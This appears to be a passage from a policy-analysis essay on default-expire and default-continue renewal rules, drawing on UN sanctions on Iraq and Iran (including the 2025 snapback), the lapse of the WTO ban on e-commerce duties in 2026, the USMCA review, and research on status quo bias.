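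After invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States and Britain reversed their position and sought an immediate end to the sanctions. In its commentary *End Game*, the Fourth Freedom Forum, an American group that studied sanctions, considered this necessary to restart Iraq's oil exports and remove barriers to trade and investment. Any permanent member could now have used the reverse veto to keep the sanctions in place. Russia, which had long favoured relief, at first insisted that inspectors certify Iraq's disarmament before the embargo ended. After weeks of bargaining, the Council lifted the trade embargo on 22 May 2003, kept a ban on arms sales and gave the oil-for-food programme six months to close.

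The reverse veto also protected other resolutions on Iraq. In 1990 the Council authorised states to use force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region, and the United States cited that authorisation in 2003 as part of its legal case for the invasion. Galbraith thinks the Council would probably have ended the authorisation before then if the resolution had included a modified voting procedure.

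### End dates and the ordinary veto

In 2000 the Council began to set time limits on sanctions. Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, traces the change to the experience of the Iraqi embargo. In May 2000 Resolution 1298 banned arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war, for twelve months. The Council would then decide whether the two governments had complied and whether to extend the ban. In July it banned uncertified diamonds from Sierra Leone for 18 months. In March 2001 it set a one-year limit on certain sanctions against Liberia.

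*Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon 2014), a study for the International Peace Institute, found that a renewable term of twelve months had become the most common arrangement. Boon dates the practice earlier than Oette does, listing several resolutions from the 1990s as time-limited. She lists Resolution 1298 as indefinite, but it contains the twelve-month clause, as Oette says. She also lists the 1993 sanctions on Libya as time-limited, but these ran without renewal until the Council suspended them in 1999.

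Boon found that sanctions meant to manage a conflict or protect civilians often had time limits, while those against terrorism or the spread of nuclear weapons usually had none. Some resolutions, such as those on Libya in 2011 and Guinea-Bissau in 2012, only committed the Security Council to review the measures. If a review ends without a decision, the sanctions stay in force, as they did in Iraq.

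The United States and Britain resisted general time limits on sanctions because they feared that a targeted government would wait for the end date instead of meeting every demand. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend the sanctions if the target did not comply. A Council working group debated the question for more than two years. Its chairman reported in December 2003 that members still disagreed on how long sanctions should last and how they should end, and the disagreement delayed a larger package of reforms.

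The Chinese, French and Russian answer did not address the veto. If sanctions have an end date, the Council needs nine votes and no veto to continue them, just as it did to impose them. Any one of the five permanent members can therefore end them by vetoing the renewal. Boon cites the fear of such a veto as one reason for keeping sanctions indefinite. She adds that continuing an existing measure is easier than getting a subject back on the Council's agenda.

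A veto in the Security Council can end sanctions that need renewal, but not sanctions that have no end date. In August 2023 thirteen members voted to renew the sanctions on Mali, China abstained and Russia voted against, so the sanctions ended that month. In March 2024 the votes split the same way on keeping the panel of experts that monitored sanctions against North Korea. Russia's veto ended the panel's work, but the sanctions, which had no end date, remained. Russia could not have lifted them without the consent of the United States, Britain and France.

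An expiry date allows sanctions to end but doesn't give Council members a reason to end them. In December 2013 the Council renewed a set of sanctions on Liberia that it had imposed ten years earlier, although Boon reports a general view that they had achieved their original aims. A UN-focused research organisation had observed that members were in no hurry to end them. Renewal had become routine because no permanent member cared enough to veto it, and the sanctions remained until the Council ended them in 2016.

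Boon proposed making twelve-month terms the norm, requiring a clear justification for indefinite sanctions, and linking the end of sanctions to objective criteria. Such criteria can make a refusal to end sanctions harder to defend, but they do not bind members' votes. The 2001 resolution on Liberia, for example, indicated that the Council would consider the country's compliance when deciding on renewal, but members remained free to vote as they liked.

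### How Resolution 2231 reversed the vote

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement on its nuclear programme with Germany, the European Union and the five permanent members of the Security Council. Iran would limit the programme and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions, including those the Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010.

Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. A new resolution would have needed nine votes, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. But if the Council had only suspended the old sanctions for a year at a time, one Western government could have ended the relief by vetoing a renewal, without claiming that Iran had done anything wrong. The negotiators instead wrote a special procedure into Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015.

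The sanctions relief began in January 2016, when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had taken certain steps, and the six earlier resolutions ended. The Council did not have to vote on whether Iran had complied, so no permanent member could block the relief at that point.

To reverse this, a state that took part in the agreement had to notify the Council of an issue that it believed was "significant non-performance". The agreement expected the state to use a separate dispute procedure first, which would normally take up to 35 days. The European Union was a party to the agreement but could not send the notification.

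The Council had thirty days from receiving the notification to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. Otherwise, the six old resolutions would apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state could stop the process by withdrawing its notification.

The Council was voting on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a veto restored the sanctions. A permanent member could send the complaint and then veto the resolution, and the other fourteen members could not save the relief within this procedure.

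Galbraith writes that the resolution effectively let any one of the seven participating states restore the sanctions, but her blog post is more precise about the veto. Germany and Iran could complain but had no veto because they lacked permanent seats. A complaint from Germany alone would not have ended the relief if nine members had voted to continue it and no permanent member had voted against it.

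Unless a state successfully used the procedure before Resolution 2231 ended, both would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the nuclear agreement took effect, and the old sanctions would not return.

### The Council's votes in 2025

The United States was the first to try the snapback procedure. It had left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Security Council that Iran was violating the agreement. It argued that it could still do this because Resolution 2231 listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this argument. The Council's president took no action on the notification, and most governments treated the sanctions relief as still in force.

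Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the agreement, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. Iran had begun exceeding the agreed limits in 2019. By August 2025, its stock of enriched uranium was more than forty times the permitted amount, and it had enriched part of it to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. The three governments offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors resume their work, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and returned to talks with the United States. Iran and the three governments did not reach a deal.

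On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 for six months, which the Council rejected on 26 September by the same count. Under Resolution 2231, the old sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

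Continuing the relief needed nine votes and received only four, so the relief would have ended even without any vetoes. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because under the ordinary procedure the Council would have had to vote to impose the sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed that resolution even if all nine opponents of the relief had supported it.

Iran, Russia and China say the notification was invalid because the three European governments had themselves broken the agreement, by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits after the United States left, and had not completed the dispute procedure. The European governments reply that Iran's violations were extensive and that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020. On 18 October 2025 Iran, Russia and China declared in a joint letter that Resolution 2231 had expired.

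If the notification was valid, the old sanctions are in force with no end date, and any permanent member can block their repeal. If it was invalid, those sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired. The European Union restored its own sanctions on 29 September 2025, but Russia and China do not accept that the UN measures bind them.

Unlike Euratom, the Security Council has no court that must decide whether its rules are in force. Sanctions committees also normally work by consensus, so Russia and China can obstruct the committee that the old resolutions created.

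### Galbraith's case for trigger terminations

Galbraith uses the term "trigger termination" for a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The designers of such a clause must decide who can activate it, what standard that actor must apply, and how long the resolution then takes to end. Resolution 2231 let a participating state activate the clause if it believed another participant had seriously broken the agreement, with a delay of thirty days.

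The Council had occasionally used narrower versions, which the UN secretary-general activated. Under a 1999 resolution, certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the secretary-general reported that it had handed over Osama bin Laden as the Council required. Under a 1995 resolution, the countdown to the end of an arms embargo would start once the secretary-general reported that the parties had signed the Bosnian peace agreement.

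Galbraith argues that such clauses make resolutions easier to pass, because a hesitant permanent member no longer has to fear that another will keep the measure in force. They can also give the activator influence while the resolution is in force, because those carrying it out know the activator might end it. An end date gives some of the same influence, but only as renewal approaches.

The Iran agreement supports the first argument. The Western negotiators insisted on the clause, and President Obama publicly defended the agreement by saying the United States could restore the sanctions alone. The evidence for the second argument is weaker. The threat did not stop Iran from exceeding the limits after 2019, and the European governments waited about six years to use the clause. Galbraith had predicted that states would rarely use such clauses, partly because acting alone is politically damaging.

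Galbraith accepted that there is a serious objection to letting a single state decide. That state might act arbitrarily, and the clause leaves the great powers in control, whereas Caron's supermajority would have shared power with the elected members. She judged Resolution 2231 lawful "with little room to spare", because a state sending a notification had to believe in good faith that there was significant non-performance. She thought other governments could ignore a notification if the state that sent it plainly lacked that belief.

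The disputes that followed were mostly about who had the right to complain. In 2020 members asked whether the United States still had that right, and in 2025 Iran's supporters questioned whether the Europeans did after their own alleged violations. Iran's uranium stock made it difficult to deny that the Europeans believed their complaint. Defining more precisely who could complain, and what would end that right, might have prevented more trouble than a stricter standard of proof.

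Galbraith's main reply is that the reverse veto also gives the decision to one state, without any standard or delay. This is a good defence of a clause that ends sanctions. If Resolution 687 had ended the ban on Iraqi oil when inspectors reported that Iraq had disarmed, the United States could not have kept it in place by refusing to agree. The inspectors would have come under more political pressure, but Iraq would have had a clearer reason to cooperate.

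Her reply works less well for Resolution 2231, where the clause ended the relief and revived sanctions that had no end date. One permanent member could bring the sanctions back, and any permanent member could then block their end. Restoring the sanctions for a year, with a vote on renewal at the end, would have limited the complaining state's power. But it would also have let Russia or China end them by vetoing the renewal, which the Western governments had designed the procedure to prevent.

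Galbraith recommends higher thresholds in most future cases. One of her examples would require two permanent members to agree that a specific standard had been met, and would impose a two-month delay. The American attempt in 2020 would have failed at once under that rule because no other permanent member supported it. The 2025 notification could still have gone ahead because Britain and France acted together, but the three governments would have had to send it by mid-August for the two months to end before Resolution 2231 expired.

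## Two trade commitments that end unless every member agrees to renew them

Five governments can veto the renewal of UN sanctions, but in two trade commitments any member can block renewal. One is the World Trade Organization's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which WTO members had to renew by consensus. The other is the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which continues past its end date only if all three governments confirm it. Neither grants an exclusive right, but both expire by default and set the highest possible threshold for renewal. Both renewals failed in 2026. The WTO ban ended on the day the talks broke up, and the USMCA remains in force until 2036.

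### How a temporary ban lasted 28 years

The WTO sets trade rules for its 166 members. In May 1998 their ministers declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", such as software downloaded from abroad. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, notes that the ban was temporary from the start. Ministers had to renew it at their conferences, held about every two years.

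The WTO has a consensus when no member present formally objects. A member that is silent or absent doesn't block a renewal, so the rule is easier to satisfy than one that requires every member to vote yes.

The ban lapsed twice during the 28 years, when the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other subjects. Ministers restored it retrospectively in 2001, and the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, restored it in August 2004. No member imposed duties in either gap.

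The ban was a political promise, so a member could not bring a WTO dispute solely because another had breached it. Duties on downloads are also hard to collect, because a customs office would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, where it came from and when it crossed the border. Jose thinks these difficulties probably deterred governments from charging them more than the ban did.

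Renewal became harder as digital trade grew. Several developing countries came to believe that the ban deprived them of tariff revenue and of a way to protect their own digital firms. Supporters of the ban replied that the revenue would be small and that consumption taxes would raise money more efficiently. Members also disagreed about what the ban covered. India, Indonesia and South Africa held that it covered only the transmission, such as the signal that carries a film, while the United States and others held that it also covered the content, such as the film itself.

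In 2022 India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block renewal, and members agreed only in the last days of the conference. Their decision was the first to include an expiry date, ending the ban on 31 March 2024 unless ministers or the General Council extended it. Under the 2024 decision, the ban would end at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and the text no longer mentioned a further extension. Members would have no time to keep negotiating after the conference, because the ban would end at the same meeting that had to decide on renewal.

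### The failure in Yaoundé

The next conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. The United States had proposed a permanent ban that explicitly covered content. Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states had each proposed extending the ban until the following conference, and India and South Africa wanted it to expire as scheduled.

Some members attached demands on other subjects to their consent. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of the ban, Brazil asked for progress in the stalled talks on agriculture. India said on 27 March that it would accept two more years if members kept a separate agreement on investment out of the WTO's rules. That agreement had 129 co-sponsors, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *MC14*, but adding it also required consensus, and India was using one decision to influence the other.

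The United States stopped seeking a permanent ban on e-commerce duties, and a new draft extended the ban to 31 December 2030 with a review after four years. The Jakarta Post's *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal over e-commerce duties* (2026) described the plan as a four-year extension with a one-year "sunset buffer", which would have given the ban the wind-down period it lacked. Brazil first wanted two years, then offered four with a review halfway through, but that offer found no support. A Brazilian diplomat argued that nobody could predict what e-commerce would look like in four or five years. The United States answered that businesses needed a longer period to plan.

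Talks ended early on 30 March without a deal. The Office of the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an agreement among the other 164 members (*Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). On that count, the draft would have passed easily under a two-thirds rule (111 votes) or a three-quarters rule (125 votes). However, the count comes from one side of the dispute, and under consensus it includes members that merely did not object.

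Brazil and Turkey would both have accepted a two-year extension of the ban and the United States would not, although Brazil and Turkey look like the holdouts if the American-backed draft is the starting point. In a press release, the United States complained that the WTO could not extend the ban "for longer than two years", which implies that a shorter extension was possible. Fernando Hernandez of Both Ends, an environmental group, accused the United States of blocking agreement on everything else because it could not get a long enough extension. The main opponents let the ban lapse although each said it would accept some extension.

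Neither side had much to lose by doing this. Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who faced a budget of zero, Brazil could refuse at little loss because no government was about to impose duties, and Brazil regained the right to impose them later. The United States had a substitute in the promises it had already obtained from dozens of countries not to tax American digital transmissions. Jose cites an analysis of nine such deals, which found that Washington had sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods.

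The failure also ended the WTO's work programme on e-commerce and a separate ban on certain complaints about intellectual property, because members had tied both to the customs ban.

### Private arrangements and attempts at revival

On 28 March, before the conference ended, 67 members announced that they would apply their own Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves. It permanently bans duties between its parties and takes effect once 45 of them have accepted it. They wanted to add it to the WTO's rules, but that also needs consensus, and other members have blocked it. In early April, 23 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, agreed not to tax each other's transmissions, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026). That stopgap ran until the General Council met in May. A longer commitment followed on 8 May. Jose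 counted 23 members in it, but a Reuters report in The Nation, a Thai newspaper, gave the number as 19.

When the Council met on 6 and 7 May, Turkey announced that it would no longer oppose a temporary extension. Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) then named only Brazil as a remaining objector. Turkey's change did not affect the result, because a single objection blocks a consensus. According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Brazil complained that the ministers who led the talks in Yaoundé had completely altered the texts prepared in Geneva. The United States had said that its compromise offer would remain open only until the May meeting ended.

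By October members were arguing about the substitute, the 67-member agreement. The United States said the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as its depositary, the official who receives each country's acceptance. The European Union disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reported that the meeting of 5 and 6 October ended without a decision on the lapsed ban.

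Hogan Lovells had expected revival to be difficult, because the ambassadors in Geneva had already failed for two years and lacked their ministers' authority. But the ministers were in Yaoundé only briefly. Cameroon later told members that most ministers leave such conferences after about two days, before the decisions begin, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). The private arrangements probably make revival less urgent, since their members already give one another duty-free treatment.

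### The review clause in the USMCA

The USMCA replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020. The first Trump administration wanted the new agreement to expire after five years unless the parties renewed it. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that this would unsettle investors. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026), a think tank commentary, presents Article 34.7 as the compromise. Robert Lighthizer, the chief American negotiator, wanted to avoid another "eternal" trade agreement, and his partners wanted a term long enough for companies to build on.

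The *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, published by Global Affairs Canada, ends 16 years after it took effect unless each party confirms that it wants a new 16-year term.

- On the sixth anniversary, the three trade ministers review the agreement, and each head of government states in writing whether to extend it.
- If all three confirm, the term is extended automatically, with another review within six years.
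- If any of them does not, the ministers must hold a review every year until the agreement ends.
- The three leaders can still extend it at any time before then by confirming in writing.

A party's silence therefore counts against renewal, whereas the WTO treats silence as consent. Article 34.6 separately lets any party withdraw on six months' notice, after which the agreement continues between the other two.

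The six-year reviews were meant to keep the end date far away. Confirmation in 2026 would have moved it from 2036 to 2042, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). If the parties confirmed on time at every review, companies would always have at least ten years of guaranteed access left, and 16 just after each renewal.

### The American refusal of July 2026

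On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted to extend the USMCA, and the United States declined. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that his government did not agree to renew the agreement "in its current form", citing the agreement's shortcomings and American trade deficits. The statement also said that the agreement "is not renewed" but remains in force. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, stressed that all existing rights, including lower tariffs and dispute settlement, continue until 1 July 2036.

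The United States wanted North American vehicles to contain 50 per cent American parts and materials, which would raise the required regional share to 82 per cent, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. It had already imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on Mexican and Canadian cars, 50 per cent on metals and 10 per cent on lumber. The talks also covered border security, migration and fentanyl. Brookings points out that governments could have discussed these issues elsewhere, but could decide on the extension only in the review. This linkage resembles Brazil's demand on agriculture, but here the holdout was the largest member.

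The United States has mostly negotiated with its partners separately. It held rounds with Mexico in May, June and July, but Canada had not begun detailed talks on the text by the time of the refusal. In October, USTR opened a public consultation for the 2027 review (Schwesig and Scharf, 2026, *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review*).

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, met President Trump for just under 20 minutes on 18 November and described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). Four days later, Greer said that Canada and the United States were fairly close to a deal but criticised Canada for admitting more Chinese electric cars (The Canadian Press, *U.S. trade chief sees progress in Canada talks, raises China concerns*, 2026). In early December, Greer said that the G20 summit could produce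 an interim agreement among the United States, Canada and Mexico (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026). Such a deal would not extend the USMCA unless all three leaders also confirmed the extension in writing.

### What the runway changed

| | WTO ban | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 166 | 3 |
| Needed for renewal | No objection from any member present | Written confirmation from all three leaders |
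| Effect of the refusal in 2026 | Ended on 30 March 2026 | Continues until 1 July 2036 |
| Later chances | A new decision by consensus | Confirmation at any time before the end date |

A runway of guaranteed years reduces how much of an agreement's value a member can put at risk by refusing an extension. At the discount factor in Gersen's example (0.9 a year), ten guaranteed years are worth about 65 per cent of a permanent agreement, so a refusal puts only the other 35 per cent at risk. Without a runway, it puts the full value at risk. The share at risk grows as the end date approaches, to 59 per cent with five years left and 90 per cent with one.

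The delay between refusal and expiry also means that a member loses less by refusing. The United States keeps every benefit of the USMCA while it bargains and can refuse again each year. Brazil's refusal ended the ban at once, and the United States then withdrew its compromise offer and pursued the same aim through smaller groups. Brazil had received no concession on agriculture by October. Sudden expiry gives a member a stronger threat, but the member can carry it out only once.

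Canada and Mexico can also wait, since their guaranteed access lasts beyond the end of President Trump's term in January 2029 and they can hope for better terms from his successor. Marcelo Ebrard, Mexico's economy minister, said after the refusal that his government was "in no rush", although he also wanted to end the uncertainty. If the agreement had ended on 1 July 2026, both governments would have faced the American demands with no time to negotiate.

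The right to withdraw weakens this protection. A government can leave in six months, so the ten years protect the other members only while it prefers to stay. President Trump has said repeatedly that the United States would do better without the agreement. His negotiators can therefore threaten either to withdraw within six months or to refuse renewal and let the agreement expire after ten years. Tariffs are a third source of pressure. The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, notes that American national-security tariffs can apply even to goods that meet the agreement's rules.

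Ten years of guaranteed access is too short for some investments. A factory that takes two years to build and 12 more to repay its cost needs 14. The agreement guaranteed 16 years in July 2020 but only ten after the refusal. The loss would probably fall harder on Mexico and Canada, because a company can avoid the risk by building in the United States. The Legal 500's commentary warns that companies may hesitate to invest and that the annual reviews could help the United States extract concessions. These are predictions, and the tariffs already in force make the effect of the end date hard to isolate. Nissan's chief executive said two models the company builds in Mexico remained profitable despite the 25 per cent tariff.

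It is too early to say whether the runway makes agreement more likely. Neither commitment had been renewed by early December, and the two cases differ in many other ways. The WTO ban had 55 times as many members as the USMCA, no enforcement, and little immediate effect when it ended. The USMCA governs about $1.6 trillion of goods trade a year. A runway removes a deadline that might force a compromise, but the deadline in Yaoundé did not produce one. Canada, Mexico and the United States can negotiate while their old rules still apply, and they need no new treaty if they succeed.

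### What a long run of renewals shows

The WTO ban shows that a commitment that needs consensus to renew can last for decades when no member gains much by objecting. Early renewals cost members very little because few products crossed borders electronically in 1998. The ban covered far more trade by 2026, so its past renewals don't show that it is secure.

Past renewals are an especially poor guide to future ones when membership is large. If each of 166 members independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of objecting, renewal would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. If that chance rose to 1 in 100, the success rate would fall to about 19 per cent. With three members, the same change would lower it only from almost 100 to 97 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence each other. A small membership doesn't help much if one member is determined to refuse,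 and the USMCA's three members did not agree to extend it at its first review.

Renewals can also continue while support weakens. The threats of 2022 and the stricter expiry terms of 2024 were better guides to the ban's prospects than the number of earlier renewals. The lapses after Seattle and Cancún may even have made the ban look safer than it was. Members restored it both times because their quarrels had been about other subjects, whereas in 2026 they disagreed about how long the ban itself should last.

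## What a default does to judgement and to the burden of proof

The WTO's ban on digital duties ended because renewal needed every member's consent. Whether an arrangement survives can also depend on status quo bias, in which people prefer an arrangement because it already exists. This bias changes the number of supporters a right has, whatever number the voting rule requires.

Suppose four of nine members would create an exclusive right today and five would not. If two of the five vote to keep it only because it already exists, it has six supporters and survives every rule in the earlier nine-member table except unanimous renewal. Under a default-continue rule, a high threshold and status quo bias both protect the right. Under a default-expire rule, a high threshold makes the right harder to renew, though status quo bias may still help it survive.

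### Experiments on status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of a business degree. The students were unpaid and had 20 to 25 minutes. Each problem had a neutral version and several versions in which one option was the current arrangement. In one neutral version, the student had inherited money and chose among four investments. In another version, a significant share of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and the student chose whether to keep it there. Students were told that taxes and fees for switching were insignificant. Each student saw only one version of a problem, so the researchers could compare groups.

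In 46 of 66 cases, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular when another option was the status quo. If a share *N* of students chose an option in the neutral version, about 0.17 + 0.83*N* chose it as the status quo and about 0.83*N* chose it when another option was the status quo. An option that would split the vote evenly in the neutral version would therefore win by 59 per cent to 41 as the status quo, and one with 39 per cent neutral support could still win narrowly. Samuelson and Zeckhauser used an election to illustrate these figures but did not claim to explain real elections.

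The same formula gives a rough idea of how a vote that needs two-thirds to renew a right might go. Renewal would need about 60 per cent support in neutral terms if voters see the right as the status quo, and about 80 per cent if they see its lapse as the status quo.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied health insurance choices at Harvard, where real money was at stake. In 1980 about 62 per cent of employees had the same Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, and several rival plans appeared over the next few years. New employees had no existing plan, so they served as a control group. Among people aged 42 to 51, 22.7 per cent of new employees chose the old plan, compared with 43.1 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980. The gap appeared in all four age groups, and fewer than 4 per cent of employees switched plans in a typical year. Some may have had good reason to stay, since changing plans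 could mean changing doctors.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, ran a preregistered repeat of four of the questionnaire problems with two groups of American participants, one of 311 and one of 316. They judged the original samples too small, with on average only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size reported. They found the bias in the problems about a road-safety budget, investments and academic jobs, but not in the fourth. In the budget problem, the odds of choosing an option were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current policy as when another option was.

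Participants showed little or no bias in the fourth problem, choosing the colour of a car on order. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because changing the colour is free and the result is predictable, whereas participants might have imagined costs in the other problems, such as moving house for a new job. If so, part of the measured bias is a reasonable response to the expected cost of change. Ending an exclusive right usually has real costs, so a vote to keep one is not in itself a sign of bias.

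Samuelson and Zeckhauser had tried to exclude such costs and offered psychological explanations instead. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they adjust too little from a starting figure. They also regret a bad outcome more when it results from a change they made than when it results from inaction.

### Whether an expiring right is still the status quo

When a right has an expiry date, doing nothing ends the existing arrangement, so a voter who likes the arrangement has to act to keep it. A voter who mainly wants to avoid responsibility for a decision may abstain and let the right lapse. Psychologists call the preference for inaction omission bias, and Xiao and colleagues cite some evidence that it operates independently of status quo bias. The two biases could therefore cancel out in a renewal vote.

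Two of the 1988 problems resemble a renewal decision. In one, students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and farmers. They read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought, which was only a precedent. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 200,000 they gave 183,000, and when it was 300,000 they gave 200,000.

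In the other problem, students leased aircraft for an airline in each of two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. In one version, 62 per cent chose a large fleet for a first year with a bad forecast, while 79 per cent chose one for a bad second year that followed a good first year. The evidence from this problem is mixed, because two of its four versions showed no significant effect, and in one of those two the difference was in the opposite direction.

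These results suggest that many voters would still see an expiring right as the status quo, although neither problem compared an arrangement that lapses with one that continues. They also suggest that the right's current breadth may influence the breadth chosen for the next term. Members who would choose a breadth of 4 when starting afresh might renew a right of breadth 8 at 6 or 7, even without an agenda setter pushing for more.

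### From students to governments

Government delegates vote on instructions and have staff to analyse the options, so the size of the bias among students is a poor guide to how delegates behave. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in organisations. Officials may stick to a policy because reversing it would suggest they had made a mistake. An inquiry into the failure of the Teton Dam found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped building a dam once it had started, even when it discovered safety flaws. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also cite a review of 29 large social programmes, in which most evaluations were inconclusive about costs and benefits but policymakers tended to regard the programmes as successes.

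Status quo bias could explain these cases, but so could the simpler fact that people who benefit from a dam or a programme defend it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat conflicting interests as a separate reason why policies persist. Governments with strong interests do break with existing arrangements, as the United States did when it left the Iran nuclear agreement. In the experiments, the bias was weaker among people with stronger preferences, so it would probably matter most for members without a firm view, whose votes often decide a close renewal.

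### When voters do not know who will gain

Unbiased voters can also keep an arrangement that most of them would be better off without. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed this with a model of majority voting in which every voter is rational and indifferent to risk. In their example, 100 voters vote on a reform that helps one industry and hurts another. Forty already work in the industry that will gain. The other sixty work in the industry that will shrink, but twenty of them will move to the growing one and end up better off.

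| Voters | Number | Effect on each | Vote if everyone knows their own result | Vote if the sixty do not know theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the growing industry | 40 | +0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Will move and gain | 20 | +0.2 | Yes | No |
| Will lose | 40 | −0.2 | No | No |

The reform creates a net gain of 4 and benefits 60 voters. If all the voters knew how it would affect them, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 in the shrinking industry know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each therefore has an expected loss of about 0.067, or (40 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.2) / 60, and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though everyone knows that a majority would favour it afterwards.

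Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that most voters will regret. Suppose that ten of 100 voters are sure to gain 0.3 each. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067, but none knows which group they will be in. Each of the ninety expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Once the reform takes effect, seventy learn that they have lost and can vote to reverse it. When voters reject a reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so a second vote goes the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this asymmetry favours the status quo.

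"Resistance to Reform" (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) describes trade reforms that authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey imposed against the wishes of business. Business later became the strongest defender of the new policies.

Voters may also not know in advance whether they would gain from ending an exclusive right. Suppose that opening a monopoly to competition would bring the gains and losses in the table. Sixty voters would vote to keep the monopoly, so under a simple majority it survives with either default. If renewal needs two-thirds, sixty votes are too few and the monopoly lapses. Twenty of its former supporters then find they are better off and would oppose bringing it back. A default-expire rule with a high threshold can thus reveal gains that voters would not discover under a simple majority. But the same rule would also end monopolies that members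 were right to keep, and they might not be able to restore one after rivals had started work.

A trial period is not always a good substitute. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people pay the cost of adapting to a reform up front, so voters may reject a temporary reform even when they would approve a permanent one. Similarly, companies might not invest in competing with a former monopolist if they expected it to regain its exclusive right within a few years.

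In *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment on the model, Ciccone disputes that the model contains a general bias against reform. Some workers would oppose the reform if they knew in advance the full cost of moving. Under uncertainty, they pay part of that cost before they learn the rest, and by the second vote they have moved and want to keep the reform. Uncertainty can therefore also produce a lasting reform that informed voters would have rejected.

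Ciccone adds that if all voters are equally uncertain, they pass exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses. In the table, each of the 100 voters would then expect a gain of 0.04 and vote yes. The reform fails in the original example because forty voters know they will gain, while the other sixty do not know how it will affect them. Ciccone's reply therefore limits the general claim but does not refute the example.

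### Setting the burden of proof

The default determines what happens to a right when there are too few votes. The burden of proof is the duty to make the case, so the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The side that needs the votes usually bears this burden too, as ICANN does when it seeks to overcome Verisign's presumptive renewal. But founders can separate the two. A treaty could let a right lapse unless members vote to renew it, and still instruct them to vote for renewal unless opponents show that it does harm.

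How strong the case must be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that continuing the right is harmful, *C* the loss from wrongly continuing it and *L* the loss from wrongly letting it lapse. Continuing has an expected loss of *pC*. Letting the right lapse is a mistake only if continuing would have been harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Members should continue the right only when *pC* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

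*p* < *L* / (*C* + *L*).

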